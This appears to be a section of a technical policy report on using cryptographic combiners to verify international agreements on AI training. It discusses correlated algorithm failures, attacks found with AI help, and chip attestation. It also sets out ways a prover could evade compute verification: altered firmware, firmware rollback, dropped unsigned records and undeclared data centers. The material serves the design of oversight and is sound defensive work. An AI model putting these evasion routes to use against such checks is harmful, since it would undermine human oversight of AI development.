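
Algorithms chosen by different countries can rest on the same mathematics. South Korea held its own post-quantum competition and announced four winners in January 2025. Three of them use structured lattices, as the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA do. If a treaty paired an American algorithm with a Korean one, a single lattice attack could easily break both.

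Overlap in internal parts is easier to miss. ML-DSA shortens messages with SHAKE, a relative of SHA-3. SLH-DSA has versions built on SHAKE and versions built on SHA-2, so states that want to pair it with ML-DSA should choose a SHA-2 version. But if their Merkle trees relied on SHA-256 alone, a failure of SHA-256 would damage both the trees and the SLH-DSA signatures. Hashing the trees with two functions, as in the running example, prevents this.

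Proof methods can fail across several schemes too, as happened with the flawed amplifiers for functional encryption.

### ROCA and KyberSlash

Two flaws show how far a mistake in shared code can spread. The first was in a software library for security chips made by the German company Infineon. The library generated RSA keys, which are products of two large secret primes. To find primes faster, it built each one from a power of 65,537, which limited the remainders the prime could leave when divided by a certain large number. For example, primes larger than 7 can leave 48 different remainders when divided by 210, but powers of 65,537 leave only 12 of them. Infineon's software used a much larger number than 210, and its primes could leave only a tiny fraction of the remainders otherwise possible.

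A Czech-led team published this flaw, known as ROCA, in 2017. The product of two such primes follows the same pattern, so anyone could recognize a weak key from its public half. The pattern also made it much easier to find the primes. The team estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing time. Estonia had to suspend the certificates of about 760,000 identity cards. The cards also supported elliptic curves, so their owners could switch to those with a software update.

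If the cards had signed with both RSA and ECDSA, ROCA would not have let anyone forge their signatures. But in 2024 Thomas Roche, a security researcher, showed that Infineon's library also leaked ECDSA keys, through a flaw nobody had noticed for 14 years. The duration of one signing step depended on a secret number, and an attacker with physical access could measure it through the chip's electromagnetic emissions. The prover in a treaty has that access because it owns the chips. A hybrid of RSA and ECDSA on one such chip could have lost both keys to flaws in a single library.

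In late 2023, researchers found KyberSlash, a timing flaw in the official example code for Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM. The code included a division that took longer for some secret values than for others on certain processors, and many libraries had copied it. In tests on two small processors, researchers recovered private keys within minutes or hours, depending on the variant of the flaw. Combining two Kyber libraries would not have helped if both had copied the division, but a hybrid of Kyber and X25519 would have kept its sessions secret.

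### The lattice attack of November 2026

Web browsers combine an elliptic-curve algorithm with a lattice-based one, and AI findings raised doubts about both in late 2026. Anthropic shared AI-found results on lattices with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group on 16 November and published them on 30 November, the same day the group released its assessment.

The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices. ML-KEM and ML-DSA calculate with polynomials that have $n = 256$ coefficients, and combine a few of them, a number called the rank. For a fixed rank, as CIRG explains, the algorithm's running time grows as

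$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

This is called quasi-polynomial growth. If the hidden constants were all 1, doubling $n$ from 256 to 512 would raise the work from $2^{64}$ to $2^{81}$ steps. For an attack that takes $2^n$ steps, the same change would raise the work from $2^{256}$ to $2^{512}$. Enlarging the polynomials therefore adds much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

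The real constants are far from 1, which is why CIRG estimated that breaking the standard versions would take an enormous number of operations. Older attacks need far fewer, and even those are impractical. Schneier (2026) had cautioned hours earlier, in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, that a result can stun cryptographers without breaking any real traffic. Anthropic's result fits that description so far. For CIRG, the open question is whether the improvements it expects will reduce the number of operations needed to break the standards.

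Other parts of the collection were reassuring. Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its results strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices, which CIRG considers meaningful evidence for their security. Anthropic itself concluded, in a passage Matishak and Martin quote, that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices."

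NIST kept its standards. In its statement of 3 December, it defended them and told organizations to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms. It is also reassessing its older standards and, according to Soghoian, will soon publish an earlier schedule for retiring them.

### The undisclosed discoveries

The US warning of 2 December concerned a different discovery. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told reporters that it affected other algorithms and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice results. Martin reports that Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. Anthropic and OpenAI later confirmed that the two sets of findings were unrelated.

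No public document names the affected algorithms, and the available evidence varies in quality:

- **The NSA's list.** Valsorda based his doubts about 256-bit elliptic curves on this list, which flags them, while the agency accepts 3,072-bit RSA and a larger curve as stopgaps. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin reads it the same way and takes RSA's place on the list as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring.
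- **Reports from people with contacts.** Soghoian cites Schneier, who heard from a source he trusts that P-256 was broken, in a sense that may be weaker than the everyday one. Soghoian also cites Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that RSA was affected as well.
- **A more cautious reading.** Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that the NSA usually recommends one algorithm per family, so leaving one out does not mean that it is insecure.

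int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) notes that even if P-256 is weaker, no public paper shows by how much. Reducing an attack from $2^{128}$ to $2^{100}$ steps would be a major discovery, but almost no one could break the curve even then. At $2^{70}$ steps, a government could. Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) concludes that current systems are less secure than people expected, but that "cracked" is too strong a word.

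Anthropic says that it and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum algorithms in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now, which suggests that both companies take the matter seriously.

### What this means for a classical and lattice hybrid

X25519MLKEM768 combines an elliptic-curve component with a lattice component. Reading a session would require practical attacks on both, and the evidence does not show that AI has produced them. The published lattice attack is impractical at the parameter sizes in use, and the curve attack, if one exists, may require more resources than most attackers have.

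The events do make it harder to count X25519 as a second safeguard. It was never a strong one for records that must stay secret for decades, because a large quantum computer would break it. Suppose the states estimate a 90% chance that X25519 fails within twenty years and a 5% chance that ML-KEM does. If the failures are independent, the hybrid has a 4.5% chance of failing, hardly better than ML-KEM alone. In the earlier example with two 5% algorithms, the chance was 1.16%, even though a fifth of the failures had a shared cause.

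A rival of the United States cannot rule out that American agencies already know a practical attack on the curve, so against them it should count on ML-KEM alone. X25519 is still worth keeping because it adds very little overhead and stops attackers who don't know such an attack. The NSA seems to agree. Valsorda points out that the agency's advisory directs users who need a hybrid to the IETF's specification, even though the most common hybrid uses one of the curves that the advisory flags. That makes sense if the agency trusts the lattice component.

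### Pairing more distant families

For signatures, ML-DSA with SLH-DSA is still the clearest choice. The main drawbacks of SLH-DSA are the size of its signatures and the computation needed to sign. The versions with smaller signatures compute about two million hashes or more per signature, which is a burden for a small security chip but manageable if the chip signs only Merkle tree roots.

Older hash-based schemes such as LMS produce smaller signatures with less work, but they rely on one-time keys, so the chip must record which keys it has used. A prover could restore an old copy of the chip's memory and make it reuse a key. Two signatures under one key reveal enough to help forge a third, so LMS is a poor choice for hardware that the prover owns.

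Key exchange has no hash-based option. NIST selected HQC, a code-based KEM, in March 2025 as a backup in case ML-KEM fails. The table shows what each possible partner would add to ML-KEM-1024, the largest version:

| Partner | Family | Both public keys | Both ciphertexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 | Elliptic curve | 1.6 kB | 1.6 kB |
| HQC, highest level | Structured code | 9 kB | 16 kB |
| FrodoKEM, highest level | Unstructured lattice | 23 kB | 23 kB |
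| Classic McEliece, a high-security version | Code with a hidden structure | 1 MB | 1.8 kB |

FrodoKEM would remain secure against an attack that needs the extra algebraic structure in ML-KEM, but not against a general advance in attacking lattices. HQC is code-based, so it differs more from ML-KEM than FrodoKEM does, but HQC and ML-KEM both hide a secret behind small errors in equations between polynomials. The errors are flipped bits in HQC and small numbers in ML-KEM. A new method for solving noisy polynomial equations might therefore affect both.

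Classic McEliece does not use such polynomial equations, but its security depends on keeping the structure of its code hidden. The August 2026 results concern that structure, so they don't apply to HQC, which has no hidden code. The trusted center can handle large keys, so it could use ML-KEM, HQC and Classic McEliece together.

The real cost of distant algorithms is that they have fewer users, so fewer people have studied them and tested their software. The formula helps to weigh this against their independence. Suppose ML-KEM has a 5% chance of failing, and a distant partner has a 10% chance because it is less well studied. If only 0.25 percentage points of each come from a shared cause, the pair fails with a probability of

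$$0.0025 + 0.0475 \times 0.0975 \approx 0.0071$$

or 0.7%. The similar pair in the first example failed with a probability of 1.16%, although each of its algorithms had only a 5% chance of failing. With these numbers, the distant partner is the better choice until its own chance of failure reaches about 19%.

### AI as a shared cause

Even algorithms with nothing in common could fail together if AI became much better at finding attacks in general. Public-key encryption is the most exposed because it depends on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI might overturn, as Pimpale argues in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026). The cryptographer Matthew Green expects AI to far outperform people at attacking ciphers such as AES as well.

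A simple calculation shows why this matters for combiners. Suppose there is a one in five chance that AI becomes very good at this work, in which case each algorithm has a 17% chance of failing. Otherwise each has a 2% chance. Overall, each algorithm's chance is still 5%. But both fail with a probability of

$$0.2 \times 0.17^2 + 0.8 \times 0.02^2 \approx 0.0061$$

or 0.6%, more than twice the figure for independent failures, even though the algorithms share no mathematics. The first failure would also be a warning about the second algorithm, whose chance of failing would rise from 5% to about 12%.

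General methods could link the combined algorithms more directly. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was a result about logical formulas, but according to CIRG it has already led to slightly faster attacks by ordinary computers on structured lattices. These attacks arose separately from Anthropic's quantum algorithm.

AI may also leave the states less time to react. If failures of the two algorithms are independent and occur at random times over twenty years, and the states replace a broken algorithm within five years, the probability that both are broken at once is only 0.11%. If replacement takes one year, this falls to 0.02%. If a single cause breaks both on the same day, the states have no time to replace one before the other fails. Replacement also doesn't protect encrypted messages that someone has already recorded. SHA-1's users had twelve years between the first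 theoretical attack and the first collision. According to NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026), cryptography is now developing faster than people are used to, and their plans need to keep up.

The case of HAWK supports both sides, because the signature scheme's weakness came to light quickly and with little effort, but before anyone depended on the scheme. HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview, working mostly on its own for about 60 hours, found a hidden symmetry in it. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that the work needed to recover a key for the smallest test version fell from about $2^{64}$ operations to $2^{38}$, a factor of 67 million. The designers withdrew HAWK from NIST's process.

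The same project improved an attack on AES. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, reports that the attack is now 200 to 800 times faster and that each discovery cost about $100,000. The attack works only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher. Schneier (2026), in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, says he is more optimistic than Green because cryptographers tend to over-engineer their designs, and the extra rounds are this kind of safety margin. Lattices and elliptic curves have no rounds to add, although larger keys can provide a margin.

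Goldwasser sees AI as a chance to find fundamental limits on what any attack can achieve, and argues that slowing research would not stop adversaries (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She shared the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The new evidence for unstructured lattices is an example of what she hopes for, but it covers one family and does not prove that no attack exists.

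AI companies may also stop looking for ways to break cryptography. int08h quotes a report in *The Information* that OpenAI told its researchers in November not to use its AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography, including factoring, discrete logarithms and lattices. That might keep dangerous methods from leaking, but it would also mean fewer early warnings of such breaks.

Finding flaws early helps a treaty only if both sides hear about them. HAWK's designers learned of its weakness and withdrew it. In December, the US government and some of its partners and companies learned more than everyone else about algorithms already in use. CIRG has asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems withstood the attempts and how much effort they spent. These records would help states better estimate how likely each algorithm is to fail, though a rival government would want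 to repeat the tests with its own models.

If AI broke every practical form of public-key encryption but left hash functions intact, much of the training-run check would still work, including its Merkle trees, commitments and hash-based signatures. Theorists call this scenario Minicrypt, a name Russell Impagliazzo introduced in 1995. The encrypted link to the trusted center would no longer be secure unless the states had exchanged secret keys by courier.

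## Where combiners fit in verifying AI agreements

The training-run check could use a combiner at every step, but only if AI hardware can run the algorithms it combines. Today's chips mostly sign with one elliptic-curve algorithm, and some of their security functions cannot be changed after manufacture.

### What the proposals ask of cryptography

In Shavit's 2023 scheme, a chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) pauses the chip at random moments and saves the model weights held in the chip's memory. The firmware hashes them with a "publicly-agreed" hash function, which the parties would have to choose. The chip then either stores the hash where only the firmware can write, or signs it, sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, and resumes work only after the server confirms receipt.

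Shavit's scheme gets its redundancy from physical inspection of randomly chosen chips. It also needs to stop owners from reverting to older firmware that doesn't log anything. The same protection would help when algorithms change, because a prover could otherwise reinstall firmware that signs with a broken algorithm.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* relies on six layers of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors for readings such as power use, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. In the first layer, chips would sign certificates that record which code and data produced a model. A full version of any layer could verify compliance on its own, and the paper describes the layers as largely independent.

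Shared cryptography could undermine that independence. If the chips, taps and sensors all signed their data with ECDSA, breaking that one algorithm would let a forger fake the evidence from all three, and only the layers that rely on people would remain. Using hybrid signatures, or a different algorithm for each layer, would reduce this risk.

Newer proposals go beyond training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to check limits on research, and acknowledges that work on verification could also guide evaders. States can still safely publish their choice of cryptographic algorithms, because a sound algorithm stays secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key.

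### What AI hardware signs with today

Many servers use SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, to check their own components. The server sends a random challenge to a component, which returns signed hashes of its firmware. The industry group DMTF develops SPDM, which became an international standard in February 2026 with the publication of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*.

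NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers the company's networking parts, including the NVLink6 switch chip and the ConnectX-9 adapter. These parts use SPDM 1.1, an early version without post-quantum algorithms. An earlier edition (NVIDIA, 2025) lists only SHA-384 and the P-384 curve.

NVIDIA's H100 processor also signs its attestations with ECDSA on the P-384 curve. So do AMD processors with confidential computing, which shields a program's data from the computer's owner. Intel designed the attestations for TDX, its version of confidential computing, around the smaller P-256 curve. Intel's choice looks worse for now because of the December doubts about 256-bit curves, though a large quantum computer would break both curves.

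Intel (2026) offers a service that checks a confidential virtual machine and an NVIDIA processor together. The check involves two signatures, but it is not a combiner because each signature covers a different device. A forger who breaks one signature's algorithm can lie about the device it covers, and the other signature does not prevent this.

SPDM 1.4 added ML-DSA, SLH-DSA and ML-KEM. But according to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025), it doesn't support hybrids, because a server and a device can agree on only one signature algorithm at a time. In workshop slides, DMTF said that hybrid support would depend on industry demand and asked companies which combinations they wanted. StorageNewsletter's *Industry Standards Groups Advance Security with SPDM Standard* reports that the new version follows the NSA's CNSA 2.0 rules, which don't require hybrids.

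A treaty could work around this because a device may hold certificates for several algorithms:

1. The server runs the exchange with ECDSA and receives the signed firmware hashes.
2. It hashes this answer together with a new random number.
3. It runs the exchange again with ML-DSA and uses the result of step 2 as the challenge.
4. The verifier accepts the device only if both signatures are valid and the firmware hashes match.

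The second signature covers the first, as in a nested hybrid. The verifier must reject any device that claims to support only one algorithm, or a prover could avoid the second check.

### What cannot change after a chip ships

When a chip starts, a small permanent program called the boot ROM checks the signature on the first piece of replaceable firmware. That firmware then checks the next piece. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* shows that the BlueField-3 network processor's certificates separate these stages. One hash covers the hardware configuration and the first replaceable firmware, and another covers the firmware that runs afterwards.

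| Part | Replaceable? | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | No | Which signatures protect the first firmware |
| Secret stored in the chip's fuses | No | Which keys the chip can safely derive |
| Circuits for hashing and curve arithmetic | No | How fast a new algorithm runs |
| Protected memory | No | Whether a new algorithm fits |
| Signing firmware | Usually | Which algorithms sign the records |
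| Certificates | Yes | Who vouches for the chip's keys |

The boot ROM's signature check matters most. If it accepts firmware with only an ECDSA signature, a prover who can forge that signature can install firmware that signs false records with any algorithm, so a hybrid signature on the records would not stop the prover.

So the combiner has to start in the boot ROM, which means waiting for a new generation of chips. LMS, the older hash-based scheme, would be a good component there. The danger of reusing keys is smaller because the chipmaker signs the firmware, does so rarely, and can protect its record of which keys it has used.

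A less obvious problem arises if the secret in the fuses is an elliptic-curve private key and new firmware hashes it to derive a key for ML-DSA. Anyone who breaks the curve can calculate the private key from the public one, then repeat the hash to get the ML-DSA key, so the two signatures together are no more secure than the elliptic-curve signature alone. If the secret is instead a random number that never leaves the chip, new firmware can use it to derive a key for any new algorithm without this problem.

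Someone also has to authenticate each new key. If chips get their ML-DSA keys through a remote update, each will probably use its old ECDSA key to sign the new one. That works only while ECDSA is secure, since anyone who could forge ECDSA signatures could register a fake key the same way. The states should therefore register post-quantum keys early, even if they don't plan to use them for years.

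Replacing the chips might cost $120 billion, a figure that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gets by multiplying 4 million H100 chips by $30,000 each. A network tap or a separate signing device would be much easier to replace, so the states could put new algorithms there first.

### A combiner for each step

These choices would suit the training-run check, with a million segments and 10,000 chips:

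| Step | Combiner | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declare the run | The government signs with ML-DSA and SLH-DSA | 34 kilobytes |
| 2. Hash and commit | Two Merkle trees, with two statistically hiding commitments per segment | Less than 1 gigabyte |
| 3. Sign on the chips | ECDSA and ML-DSA at first, with SLH-DSA replacing ECDSA when the hardware allows | 1 to 8 gigabytes a day |
| 4. Encrypt the records | ML-KEM, Classic McEliece and X25519, with every ciphertext hashed into the key | 1 megabyte for each new public key |
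| 5. Draw the segments | XOR of random numbers that both sides committed to | Less than 1 kilobyte |

The chip signatures are the only item whose cost depends much on the design. If each of the 10,000 chips signs once a minute, they produce 14.4 million signatures a day, at 96 bytes each for ECDSA P-384 and 4,627 for ML-DSA-87. A chip can instead put its 60 records from each hour into a small Merkle tree and sign only the root:

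| Algorithms | Data per day, signing every minute | Data per day, signing hourly roots |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | 1.4 GB | 23 MB |
| ECDSA P-384 and ML-DSA-87 | 68 GB | 1.1 GB |
| ML-DSA-87 and SLH-DSA-256s | 496 GB | 8.3 GB |

To prove that one minute's record belongs to a signed root, the prover supplies six neighboring hashes, or 192 bytes for each hash function. However, the current hour's records have no signature yet, so a prover could cut the power after 50 minutes and lose them. The agreement should therefore count a missing hour as a failed check unless the prover can explain it.

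Even 68 gigabytes a day is manageable. It averages about 6 megabits a second for the whole data center, and a 90-day run would produce about 6 terabytes, roughly the size of three checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model. For SLH-DSA, signing time is a greater constraint than data volume. A small security processor that computes 20,000 hashes a second would need at least 100 seconds to produce one of the compact signatures, which is too slow for signing every minute but acceptable for signing once an hour.

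Signing once a minute may also be more than a treaty needs. Shavit's example assumes each chip saves its weights about once every ten days. At that rate, 10,000 chips would sign 1,000 records a day, and the ECDSA and ML-DSA signatures on those records would take up less than 5 megabytes.

### One algorithm from each state

The United States and China could each contribute an algorithm at every step, and both would have to verify. China has national standards for signatures (SM2), hashing (SM3) and encryption (SM4). *Introduction to Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)* (Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards, 2026) lists all three as ISO/IEC standards too. SPDM has supported them since version 1.2, so the industry has already done some of the technical work.

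For hashing, SHA3-256 and SM3 would be a reasonable pair today, since their designs differ more than those of SHA-256 and SM3. Choosing a pair for signatures is harder. SM2 uses a 256-bit elliptic curve, so a quantum computer would break it, and the doubts about curves of that size may also apply to it. If the chips signed with ML-DSA and SM2, China would be relying on an American standard for protection against quantum computers.

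China does not yet have its own post-quantum standard. The institute announced a worldwide call for new algorithms in February 2025 and began accepting public-key and hash proposals in October 2025, with final updates due by the end of June 2026. It also plans a call for block ciphers. The Quantum Insider's *China Expects Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards Within Three Years* (2026) reported in March that China expected national standards by about 2029 and was interested in lattices without extra algebraic structure.

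China's state broadcaster reported that 119 candidates were in public review by September 2026 (王, 2026, *AI破解“抗量子密码” 网络安全何以保障*). The Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners used an AI model to examine some of them and found more than 30 flaws in over ten schemes. Wang Anyu, a Tsinghua University researcher, says in the report that Anthropic's lattice attack does not threaten systems in use but shows that the structure behind the main American standards is less solid than people thought. A Tsinghua team has designed a scheme without that structure.

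Pairing a Chinese lattice-based signature with ML-DSA would have the same drawback as pairing FrodoKEM with ML-KEM: both schemes rely on lattices, so one mathematical advance could break both. A Chinese hash-based or code-based signature would be a better choice, regardless of its political value.

An algorithm's origin is also less clear than the name of its standard suggests. Wang notes in *PQC in China and the development of PQC in Tongsuo* that Jintai Ding, who works at a university in China, co-invented both ML-KEM and the broken signature scheme Rainbow. A Chinese negotiator who rejected ML-KEM as American would be rejecting an algorithm that Ding helped invent.

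### The unexplained table in Russia's standards

Russia's designers didn't fully explain its hash function Streebog or its cipher Kuznyechik. Both algorithms use the same table, called an S-box, which replaces each of the 256 possible byte values with another. The table matters because most other steps in these algorithms are linear operations, which an attacker could undo with ordinary algebra.

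In 2019 the French cryptographer Léo Perrin showed that the table follows a compact algebraic rule, although its designers said they had found it by random search. The rule divides the byte values into regular groups, and the table maps almost every group into a group from another regular division. Only about $2^{83}$ of the roughly $2^{1684}$ possible tables have this form. A randomly chosen table would have it with a probability of about $2^{-1601}$, so the structure is almost certainly deliberate.

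Nobody has turned the structure into an attack on either algorithm, and it may have an innocent purpose, such as cheaper hardware. However, researchers had already built demonstration ciphers whose back doors also relied on tables that map one partition of values to another. Without an explanation from the designers, outsiders cannot rule out a similar back door here.

If Russia joined an AI agreement and nominated its hash function Streebog, the other states would not have to settle whether Streebog has a back door before using it in Merkle trees. If each hash function had its own tree, a back door in Streebog alone would not let the prover swap a record. For encryption, the other states could apply their own cipher first and Russia's Kuznyechik second, with independent keys, so that Kuznyechik never handled the readable text.

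American designs have met the same suspicion. In 2018, ISO's experts rejected two NSA ciphers, Simon and Speck, after delegates from several allied countries complained that the agency had not justified its choices well enough.

### What a joint review would have to check

A combiner makes joint review easier because the states don't have to agree that each algorithm is secure. They mainly need to know that a rival's algorithm cannot cause harm in other ways:

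- **Does it always work?** A signature scheme that occasionally rejected honest signatures could let its designer provoke false accusations.
- **Can it leak data?** A hash function might reveal part of a record, and a signature can carry a hidden message.
- **Can each state write its own program?** The specification must be complete enough that two teams who have never met get the same output for every test example.
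- **Where do the constants come from?** Anyone should be able to repeat the procedure that produced them.

The third requirement may matter most in practice, because a combiner can stay secure even if an algorithm designed by a rival is weak, but may not if it runs code the rival wrote. Each state should write its own implementation of both algorithms, and preferably run them on separate devices.

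Chinese and foreign reviewers already have some contact. *后量子密码国际会议在南京举行 聚焦金融业密码迁移路径* (潘, 2026) reports on a conference in Nanjing on 28 and 29 November 2026, where Chinese and foreign experts publicly reviewed the new Chinese candidates, the first such review at an international conference. Markku-Juhani Saarinen of Tampere University in Finland discussed the security of the candidates' implementations, and Dustin Moody of NIST spoke about the American standards. A treaty review would also need a fixed timetable, access to design documents and a way to report flaws without revealing how a government found them.

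The states would also need somewhere to keep the list of accepted algorithms and keys. A standards and monitoring organization similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, one of the institutional models in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, could keep the list.

Firmware could also require approval from both states. If the boot ROM required a signature from each government, neither could secretly install a version that stopped logging. But either could then block an urgent security fix. The agreement might let chips with a known flaw keep running under closer inspection while the governments resolved the dispute.

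### Two signatures from one chip

A signature shows which key signed a record, but not whether the record is true. If altered firmware counts only one operation in every hundred, the chip will still produce valid signatures on the false total with ECDSA, ML-DSA and any other algorithm the states add. A chip with unaltered firmware will also sign a false description of the training data if the prover's software supplies one.

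Compromised hardware is a serious possibility. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a count of 55 vulnerabilities found in Intel and AMD security technologies in 2024. Researchers with physical access have also repeatedly extracted attestation keys from commercial hardware.

A rough calculation shows how much this limits a hybrid. Suppose each algorithm and each device has a 5% chance of failing within twenty years, and two algorithms have a 1.16% chance of both failing, as in the earlier estimate with some shared causes. If devices fail independently of the algorithms and each other, the chance that someone can forge records is:

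| Arrangement | Chance of forgery |
|---|---|
| One algorithm on one chip | 9.8% |
| Two algorithms on one chip | 6.1% |
| Two algorithms on two separate devices | 1.8% |

In the second row, most of the remaining risk comes from the chip. Even a perfect signature algorithm would only reduce the total to 5%. The states would gain more by moving the second signature to another maker's device than by adding a third algorithm.

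The second device also has to take its own measurements. If it only signs what the AI chip sends, it will certify the same false records. A network tap can record a sample of the data that passes between chips, and a power meter can show that a supposedly idle data center is busy. The verifier then compares these readings with the prover's declaration.

Inspection helps detect hardware tampering, because most physical attacks leave marks. For a prover with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that inspecting about 771 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run of about $10^{25}$ operations within a month. This assumes that the verifier knows about all the chips. An undeclared data center would send no records, so no combination of algorithms could expose it.

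### Complexity and false alarms

The NSA's objection that hybrids add complexity is stronger for treaty verification than for web browsers, because some of the code would run in the most trusted part of the chip, where mistakes are hard to fix.

The objection is weaker for hashes and signatures than for encryption and random numbers. A verifier can see whether a record has two valid signatures, and can recompute both hashes when the prover opens the record. But nobody can tell from a session key whether both secrets went into it, or from a random number whether both generators ran, as Juniper's customers found out. The states should therefore be most careful about complexity in steps 4 and 5, and test the complete combination as well as its parts.

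False alarms are a more specific worry. A correct program never rejects a genuine signature from a sound scheme, but files get damaged, certificates expire and software versions differ. Suppose each of two checks wrongly fails 0.1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is

$$1 - 0.999^2 \approx 0.2\%$$

With 240,000 hourly roots a day, a second signature would raise false alarms from 240 to 480 a day. Even 240 is too many if each alarm starts a diplomatic dispute.

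Most of these alarms would disappear if the chip could send its record again. If the errors are random and independent, each check fails twice in a row only once in a million cases, which leaves about one false alarm every two days. Retries don't help with lasting faults, such as an expired certificate, but those tend to affect many chips at once and are easy to recognize.

The second signature can also help explain an alarm. If someone alters a record after the chip has signed it, both signatures become invalid. If only one is invalid, the most likely cause is a fault in one program or certificate. But a forger who had broken ECDSA but not ML-DSA would produce the same pattern, so the verifier should never accept a record with only one valid signature. It should first ask for a new copy, then inspect the chip if that copy also fails.
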